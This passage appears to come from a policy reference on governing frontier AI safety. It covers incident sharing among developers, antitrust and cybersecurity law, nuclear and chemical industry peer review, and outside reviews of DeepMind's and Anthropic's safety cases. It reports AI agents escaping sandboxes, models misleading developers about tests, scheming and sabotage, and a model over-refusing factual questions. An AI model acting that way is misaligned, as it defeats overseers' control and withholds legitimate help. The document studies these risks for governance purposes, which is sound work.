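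An exchange could also delay its warnings, as NASA does with railroad reports, but other developers would stay exposed in the meantime. If the five recipients have the same gap in their sandboxes, and each has a 2% chance per month of an escape through it, a three-month delay would lead to an average of 0.3 additional escapes per report.

A trusted intermediary, like NASA in aviation, would preserve more of a report's usefulness, because its staff could turn the incident into something recipients could check. For the DNS gap, the staff could send every member a short program that tests whether a sandbox can reach an outside server. Members would learn almost nothing from the program about whose agent had escaped or what it was doing. This approach works less well for a failure that depends on how a company trained its model, because a useful test might reveal the training method.

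An intermediary can also leak the data it receives. Gal-Or and Ghose report that NGSS, a British security company, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws, after claiming that CERT had passed NGSS's findings to third parties. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and published the details. An intermediary for frontier AI would be an attractive target because it would hold descriptions of unfixed weaknesses at several leading developers.

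A group with so few members can more realistically promise confidentiality than anonymity. Recipients may know or guess who sent a warning, but they agree not to repeat it or use it commercially. This protects the sender from public exposure, but its competitors, which it may worry about most, still see the warning.

### Is it legal for competitors to share?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to do. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a note by lawyers, calls that statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and defensive techniques. It warns that discussing model capabilities,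 release dates and training investment is riskier, because companies compete on these.

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, is the most sensitive. If a developer tells its competitors that its unreleased model is much better at hacking, it warns them of a danger but also reveals what its next product may be able to do. The limits on use are meant to keep this information out of competitors' product decisions, but an executive who has read the warning can't forget it when planning the company's next release.

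The uncertainty already seems to limit sharing. Unnamed sources cited by Hindustan Times said that companies were withholding some data on distillation because they didn't know what antitrust guidance allowed. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They had not published a replacement as of *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical 2026 commentary by aicentral.

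A broader dispute over whether AI companies may slow development together has complicated the question. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a wide exemption that would let them do so. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected that regulation combined with an exemption looked like "moat-digging", a way for leading companies to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A private lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, September 2026).

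Exchanging safety data needs much less legal protection than a joint slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption even for coordinated slowdowns, but many wanted guidance from antitrust agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific exchange in advance. A favorable answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, although courts might find it persuasive. The head of the department's antitrust division has also offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

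Representative Bob Latta proposed firmer protection in June. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would exempt companies that exchange information in good faith and only to reduce certain AI security risks. These include a model's potential to substantially reduce people's ability to monitor or contain it, so a warning about a sandbox escape would probably qualify. A recipient would need internal controls to prevent the information from being used for other purposes, and the exemption for exchanging information wouldn't cover price-fixing or exchanges of cost data. Companies could also coordinate delays if they first notified the attorney general and the FTC.

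The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove its good faith. The amendment also wouldn't protect the company from victims' lawsuits or the loss of customers. It would remove one legal risk of sharing, but it wouldn't give any company a reason to stop free-riding.

### A cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects a related kind of exchange. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or a method of defeating a security control, and measures to defend against them. Companies may share these with the federal government, and Riley notes in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that they may also share them with one another. The act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, includes an antitrust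 exemption, and exempts information given to the government from public-records requests.

It probably covers a warning that hackers are trying to steal model weights. The DNS gap may also qualify, as a security weakness that an agent could exploit. But a finding that a model misled its developer about a test result would be much harder to describe as a cyber threat, even though it could be a serious defeater for a safety case.

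Companies also can't count on the act to last. It was due to expire in September 2025 and has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December 2026, which was still its expiry date as of 23 November. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defense bill that would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version, and a vote to do so failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

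If the act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but new exchanges don't get the same assurance. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to stop sharing for a few weeks, which could be long enough for an attacker to use the same method against several companies.

### Should a warning to rivals trigger a report to government?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will tell each other less if sharing creates a duty to report to the government. It also argues that near misses and other minor events generally belong in voluntary exchanges.

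The American state laws tie the duty to report to the incident itself, so telling the Forum about an incident doesn't create that duty. The warning about sharing is still reasonable. Sharing leaves a dated record of what the developer knew, which an attorney general could use to show that a report was late.

Recipients have a similar problem. A developer that receives a warning about DNS servers may check its logs and find that one of its agents escaped in March. If that incident meets the legal definition, the developer must now report it, a duty it would have avoided by ignoring the warning.

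However, if regulators relied on voluntary exchanges for events below the legal threshold, they could miss serious ones. California's threshold is so high that the Hugging Face breach fell below it. Six developers could hear about a similar breach through the Forum while the state, and perhaps even the victim, knew nothing about it. The developers would learn from it, but nobody outside the industry could ask whether their safety cases were still valid. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments, but a voluntary arrangement would let its members decide which events to pass on.

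Under a better rule, regulators would agree not to use a message sent through the exchange as evidence against its sender, much as the FAA can't use a pilot's report to NASA. They could still act on the developer's own logs, and the developer would still have to report any incident that met the legal definition. When a member reports that an outsider was harmed, the exchange could also require the member to confirm that it has told the victim.

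Federal cybersecurity law already keeps reporting to the government fairly separate from sharing with competitors. The 72-hour reporting rule for critical infrastructure is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. A company can avoid filing twice if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an agreement with CISA, but this exception doesn't cover a company that has told only its competitors.

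## Does review by peers change what companies do?

A developer would find it harder to ignore a rival's engineers inspecting its sandbox than a warning received through an exchange. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants for more than four decades. The plants became much more reliable, though tighter regulation probably explains a good share of the improvement. American chemical companies that joined a program with shared codes but no inspections did not cut pollution faster than other companies. On a much smaller scale, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025.

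### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged trust in every nuclear company, including those that ran their plants well, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a bad accident at one plant could ruin the whole industry.

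A review works roughly like this:

1. INPO collects data from each plant all year round, covering events, equipment and power output. Managers can compare their own reactors with the rest of the industry, according to American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).
2. About every two years, a team visits the plant for around two weeks. It combines INPO's own staff with experienced people on loan from other plants, who watch crews at work as well as reading their procedures.
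3. If the team finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", and the plant has to respond.
4. INPO presents its findings to the company's chief executive and gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.
5. At an annual meeting, the chief executives see one another's grades. The public does not.

A chief executive could dismiss a consultant's report, but it is embarrassing to face his counterparts when they all know his plant was rated 4. They also have a reason to press him to improve, since an accident at his plant would hurt them too.

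A poor grade can also cost a plant money. The plants insure their property through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the federal regulator, thinks a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. He also traces INPO's founding to the Price-Anderson Act, under which every reactor's owner must contribute to compensation after a severe accident at any plant. The maximum contribution now exceeds $150 million per reactor, but in 1979 it was only $5 million, so fear for the industry's future was probably the stronger motive.

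INPO has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it. The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and fines them for violations, as GAO described in 1991. It can also shut them down. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant by 2000, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and then ordered it to shut down.

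Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggest that INPO needed this support. For years, INPO had pressed the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve, with little success. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the closed plant losing money every day, INPO told the company that its senior management was to blame, and its chief executive and president soon left.

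INPO has generally kept its findings from the public. When a campaign group sued for safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them, because INPO did not normally release such material. This arrangement lets plants be candid with less risk of publicity, while the regulator still sees some of the findings. But people living near a plant can't learn what grade it got.

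### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by 1990. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but his evidence comes from interviews and documents. A statistical comparison is difficult because every company operating a plant joined INPO, leaving no non-members.

The NRC also became much stricter after Three Mile Island. It stationed inspectors at every plant and tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Any of these changes could have reduced shutdowns, and the NRC made them at about the time INPO was founded.

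From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Davis and Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that this restructuring and the resulting mergers raised reactors' output by about 10%, mostly by shortening outages. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate at the reactors that were sold, and may have improved.

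The timing helps to separate these causes. American reactors produced 56% of their potential output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Most of that gain came more than a decade after INPO's founding, so INPO can't account for all of it. Automatic shutdowns fell mainly in the 1980s, too early for new owners to have caused the decline. That leaves INPO and the NRC as possible causes, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Since INPO relied on the NRC's power at Peach Bottom, it may not make sense to ask what INPO would have achieved alone.

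### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The chemical industry also feared that one company's disaster would hurt the rest. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to join.

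King and Lenox describe a program with six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes set requirements for companies' practices but not for their results. For instance, a company had to reduce its waste continually, but could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

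To test the program, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of a highly toxic substance could count 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from one of its size and type:

***relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions***

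If similar facilities typically emitted 100 weighted units and one emitted 130, its relative emissions would be 30 units before King and Lenox standardized the scale. They averaged the standardized scores across each company's facilities and tracked how each company's average changed.

Companies with worse records were more likely to be members. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, but that comparison rested on few cases because few companies did either during the study. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the program made members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

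Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. Another possibility is that members had reported their emissions more carefully from the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a more negative conclusion. It studied more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Because companies choose whether to join, the study used regulatory pressure on each company to predict membership. The estimate assumes that this pressure affects a plant's pollution only through membership, which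 is hard to verify.

In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, so its managers want to learn how other companies prevent one. Pollution mostly harms people outside the company, which can save money by leaving the cleanup to others. Sharing good practice may be enough to improve safety when the company bears most of the harm, but not when others do.

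This distinction matters for AI. A developer has its own reasons to stop an agent from deleting its training data, and would probably welcome a rival's advice on how to prevent this. It has less to lose when an agent sends a false tip to the police, so in that case it has more need of someone to hold it to its promises.

Unlike INPO, the early version of Responsible Care had no inspection by knowledgeable outsiders and no penalty for failing one. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose explicit sanctions, because a company can otherwise use its membership as a smoke screen. The public can't tell members that do the work from members that do none of it, because they all share a logo.

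The chemical association told the Duke Chronicle that by 2002 it had replaced its old codes and introduced a mandatory security program with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Because of these changes, studies of the 1990s program provide little evidence about whether the later version worked. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs rely on impartial checks and a threat from government or campaigners.

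### A randomized trial in British hospitals

The records from both industries allow other explanations, and a randomized trial can rule out some of them. *A Randomised Trial of Peer Review* (Roberts and colleagues, 2010) reports on the National COPD Resources and Outcomes Project, which tested peer review in British hospitals that treat chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

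The trial randomly divided about 100 hospital respiratory units into two groups. Units in one group exchanged visits with a partner hospital, while the others carried on as usual. The visiting teams included clinicians, managers, patients and the officials who paid for care. They looked at four services, including rehabilitation and breathing support, and helped their hosts plan improvements.

After a year, the two groups differed little in the number or quality of services they offered, though most participants described the visits as useful. Some improvements may have needed more than a year, or money that the doctors didn't control. But the visits were also designed to be supportive, with no grades for other hospitals to see and no penalty for failing to improve, so they resembled INPO's second step without the pressure that follows it. The trial also gives a reason not to rely on participants'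 opinions of a review, since they can enjoy it and learn from it without changing much.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a companion report (OpenAI, 2025).

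| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Flattery of users, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, making up facts, scheming |
| Access | Public programming interface, with some safety filters relaxed; no view of the models' private reasoning | Public programming interface, with some safeguards relaxed |
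| Main criticisms | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests | Claude refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini |

Each company's review included favorable findings about its competitor's models. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models, and OpenAI found Claude very good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

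It is harder to show that the exercise changed anything. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and that GPT-5, released before the reports came out, had improved on several of them. Anthropic similarly reported progress with Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company identified a change it had made to a model because of the other's tests. Both said they had learned how to improve their own tests, which is a modest benefit.

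The exercise also showed that a company that knows its own models well may still test a competitor's badly. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the transcripts, almost certainly because the software didn't suit them. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, partly because organizing them takes so much effort. They thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers.

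iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service by using Claude for competitive purposes.

The companies discussed a second exchange in 2026, this time under a legally binding contract. Each would have tested the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data, but Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reported that the proposal excluded unreleased models. Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 22 September, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that negotiations were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had fallen through at the contract stage. The Information's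 headline for the original report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, also suggests that the companies had stopped short of signing.

Even a signed deal would have been very different from an INPO visit. OpenAI and Anthropic tested finished products from outside, whereas an INPO team watches how a company runs its plant. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing and development. A competitor with access only to released models could not have found the misconfigured DNS server described at the beginning of this reference, but an engineer who had set up similar sandboxes and had two weeks to examine this one might well have.

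### Which of INPO's conditions hold for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on analogies between AI and nuclear technology, and argues that discovering why a nuclear policy would not work for AI can itself be useful. The table compares the circumstances of the two older programs with those of frontier AI.

| Condition | Nuclear plants under INPO | Chemical companies in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers in late 2026 |
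|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | Rare at first; common after many states opened their markets | Strong | Strong |
| Effect of another company's accident | Could close every plant | Damaged the whole industry's reputation | Could bring stricter rules, but could also bring new customers |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and peers | The company itself | The company itself, and outside evaluators on agreed terms |
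| Result of a bad review | Embarrassment, costlier insurance, possible shutdown | Mild pressure from other members | Bad publicity, possible lawsuits |
| Membership | Every operator, until the recent startups | A minority of companies, but most of the output | No comparable body yet |

Competition is the most obvious difference, but it may not be the decisive one. INPO survived the opening of electricity markets, and Hausman's findings suggest that safety did too. However, INPO was nearly 20 years old by then, and electricity is the same product whoever generates it, so a nuclear operator can't use another plant's maintenance schedule to build a better product, while an AI engineer may be able to use a rival's training methods that way.

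Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator from serving at two labs at once. Developers that want such limits on independent evaluators are unlikely to admit a competitor's engineers on easier terms.

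The idea of a shared fate fits AI companies better. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* applies Rees's phrase to them, describing them as hostages of one another. That description suits a catastrophe better than the much smaller incidents of 2026, from which rivals could even gain customers. The threat that unites the companies is therefore weakest for the modest failures that a peer reviewer would find most often. AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which makes one company's poor safety record a cost for all.

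The largest gap is that no regulator could shut down a developer. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary and says it signaled that no regulation was coming for now. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of INPO's advisory board suggests that government may no longer be able to credibly threaten intervention.

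That may now be too pessimistic. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators that same week and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Pressure weaker than the power to shut companies down can evidently influence what they agree to, although a lawsuit takes much longer than a shutdown order and comes after the harm.

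INPO's recent trouble recruiting startups shows how much depends on such pressure. Membership is voluntary, and only one of nine new nuclear startups had joined, according to E&E News reporting relayed by Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*. A former NRC official said these businesses question any expense that doesn't contribute directly to profit. They were founded after Three Mile Island, and some may not see why they should pay to reassure older companies. An AI scheme founded by today's leading developers could have the same trouble recruiting newcomers.

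### Would rivals go easy on each other?

The best reason to use competitors as reviewers is that they know where to look. Someone who has run a large training project knows which alarms engineers mute and which shortcuts they take before a deadline. Outside evaluators may be excellent at testing models but have never operated a system of that size. The INPO adviser argues that a review by people who don't know what they are looking for can be worse than none. A clean report from such a team would create false confidence in a safety case.

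Reviewers may go easy on companies that could soon review them. If two developers review each other, each is certain to be reviewed by the company it criticized. With six developers and random assignment, the chance that a developer's next reviewer is the company it just reviewed is only one in five, but it will happen eventually. Competitors could also be too harsh, since a finding that delays a rival's launch may be worth a lot of money. Outsiders have some chance of spotting either bias when tests of released models are published, but not when visits are confidential.

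Accounting is an uncomfortable precedent for peer review in AI. From the late 1970s, large American audit firms checked one another's quality controls. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had received a clean review from Deloitte. The review covered Andersen's systems in general, not the Enron audit, so it doesn't prove that Deloitte was lenient. But it gave the public no warning, and later that year Congress created an independent board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

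Peer review should also be kept separate from the industry's lobbyists. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). INPO leaves lobbying to a separate association. The commission later warned against putting the drilling body inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, but the oil companies put their new safety center there.

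The joint body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will have to make the same choice. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to a proposal modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The Authority can fine or expel its members, and a federal regulator supervises it. If the AI body copied only the industry funding, it would look more like early Responsible Care. Smaller companies are also suspicious. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

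As a workable compromise, the body could employ its own inspectors, many of them former staff of the developers. The INPO adviser thinks enough top engineers care about keeping AI under control to fill such a team, even if their employers won't lend them. One or two current employees from different competitors could join each visit, where they would see the monitoring and the sandboxes but not the training methods. A second team could repeat a sample of the checks, as in Gujarat, to catch reviewers who had been too lenient or too severe. The regulator would also need to see any serious finding that a developer failed to fix, because otherwise the inspectors would have no more power than INPO had at Peach Bottom before 1987.

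## Can outside reviewers and incident reports improve an AI safety case?

Even reviewers with little access have found serious gaps in AI safety cases, and Anthropic has rewritten parts of its risk reports in response to criticism. There is no public evidence that a review has changed a developer's decision to release a model. Reviewers also rely on the developer's record of incidents, so underreporting weakens both their conclusions and the safety case. Britain has used safety cases for much longer in offshore oil and military aviation, with mixed results.

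### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a British oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and that the night shift, unaware of this, had started the pump. In 1990 he recommended that every operator write a safety case for each platform, and that no platform operate until the regulator had accepted its case. The government adopted the rule in 1992.

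The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has recorded a long-term fall in oil and gas leaks since the 1990s. This is encouraging because a leak started the Piper Alpha disaster, but it is weak evidence that safety cases caused the fall. HSE's detailed database of leaks began only in October 1992, also on Cullen's recommendation, so there is no comparable count from before the new regime. Other changes came at about the same time. HSE had just taken over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, and operators were improving their emergency valves and systems for authorizing maintenance.

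Every British platform needed a safety case, so there is no group without one for comparison. Norway didn't require its regulator to accept a British-style safety case, yet leaks on its platforms also fell sharply in the 2000s. The British figures depend on operators reporting their own leaks, and they vary considerably from year to year. HSE counted 61 of the more serious leaks in the year to March 2009 and 85 in the following year, under the same rules.

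An accepted safety case also didn't guarantee that a platform was well maintained. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found widespread problems with the maintenance of safety-critical equipment.

### A safety case that became paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire most likely started when fuel touched a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with a Ministry of Defence team. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that competent work on the safety case would have revealed the danger.

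Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review found that almost everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE presented the work as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without properly checking BAE's work, so its involvement improved only the appearance of the safety case.

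In November 2004, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning, but it prompted no proper re-examination of the safety case. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of reassurance. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered the proposal but rejected it.

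The Nimrod Review identifies two things that the Nimrod's safety regime lacked and an AI regime would need: a reviewer who looks for flaws in the safety argument, and a rule that the argument must be re-examined after an incident. The review investigated only one accident, so it can't show how often safety cases fail this way.

### Six outsiders read DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. This conclusion follows from two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need both a top human's ability to act unnoticed and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that tests show Gemini lacks at least one of these.

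Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument from outside. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents. A compliance audit would have asked whether DeepMind had kept its promises, whereas they asked whether its argument held up. They proceeded as follows:

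1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others.
2. The team worked out what the main claim covered, and drew up its own account of the system and of how it could cause harm.
3. Two reviewers took one branch of the argument each, checked every step for defeaters, and then criticized each other's work.
4. The team judged how strongly DeepMind's test results supported each claim.
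5. It wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's natural bias toward its own conclusion. QinetiQ could have done the same with the Nimrod.

Barrett and colleagues found the first premise poorly supported. DeepMind had argued that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

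Only CrowdStrike is a full counterexample, because Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion the reviewers use to define severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, so DeepMind could instead make the weaker claim that deliberate sabotage is harder to get past colleagues than an honest mistake, but it would need evidence for that claim. The reviewers found that DeepMind had labeled the evidence for its original premise "threat modelling and examples" but supplied little of either.

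Barrett and colleagues found the second premise better supported. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Inferring a lack of ability in real use from poor test results requires an argument that the tasks resemble real use and that the model performed as well as it could. The reviewers also thought that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests of the model and said too little about how it would manage changes, maintain oversight and learn from incidents.

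Many of their objections concern missing information:

- DeepMind did not define "severe harm".
- It did not explain whether the "AI model" included the tools, memory and safeguards that would surround it.
- "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- The published case included no log of hazards, no target for how low the risk should be, and no estimate of the risk that remained.
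- DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors for about four months, but gave no measurable sign by which anyone could tell that it had stopped holding.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of the gaps are much less serious. Barrett and colleagues also praise it for being unusually explicit about its argument and its possible weaknesses.

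Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, which parts are weakest, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Reviewers should be able to see logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the promised controls were running. If a company has to keep some evidence secret, it should disclose that the evidence exists and show it to trusted reviewers. Barrett and colleagues also want the case to list the company as its author, instead of named employees, and want the company to develop it in a no-blame culture. Staff will find it easier to accept that an argument has failed if nobody blames them for it.

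A regulator with few staff could probably begin with a much shorter review. Many of the problems were already visible when the six reviewers compared notes after their first reading. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have returned the case and asked for what was missing before continuing.

### What METR learned with more access

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with far more access. Its first review covered a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and METR's review.

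For the pilot, METR received the unredacted report, put questions to staff, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which METR's own assessment depended. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, that reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic replied that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this exchange, which is the best example so far of a review correcting a factual claim on which an AI safety argument depended. A team like Barrett's could have raised the question but had no way to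 get an answer.

METR found another error in 2026, in the section of an Anthropic risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and wrote that none of them believed the model had reached the threshold of replacing an entry-level researcher. But five had initially given more worrying answers. When Anthropic contacted them, four changed their answers and one never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

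A larger flaw was that the survey's most reassuring answer gave the model a less than 50% chance of reaching the threshold within three months. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR also worried that contacting only the employees who gave worrying answers could push employees toward reassuring ones, though it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw.

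The table compares METR's reviews with the one by Barrett and colleagues. METR called an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

| | DeepMind's safety case | Anthropic's pilot report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Barrett and colleagues | METR | METR | METR |
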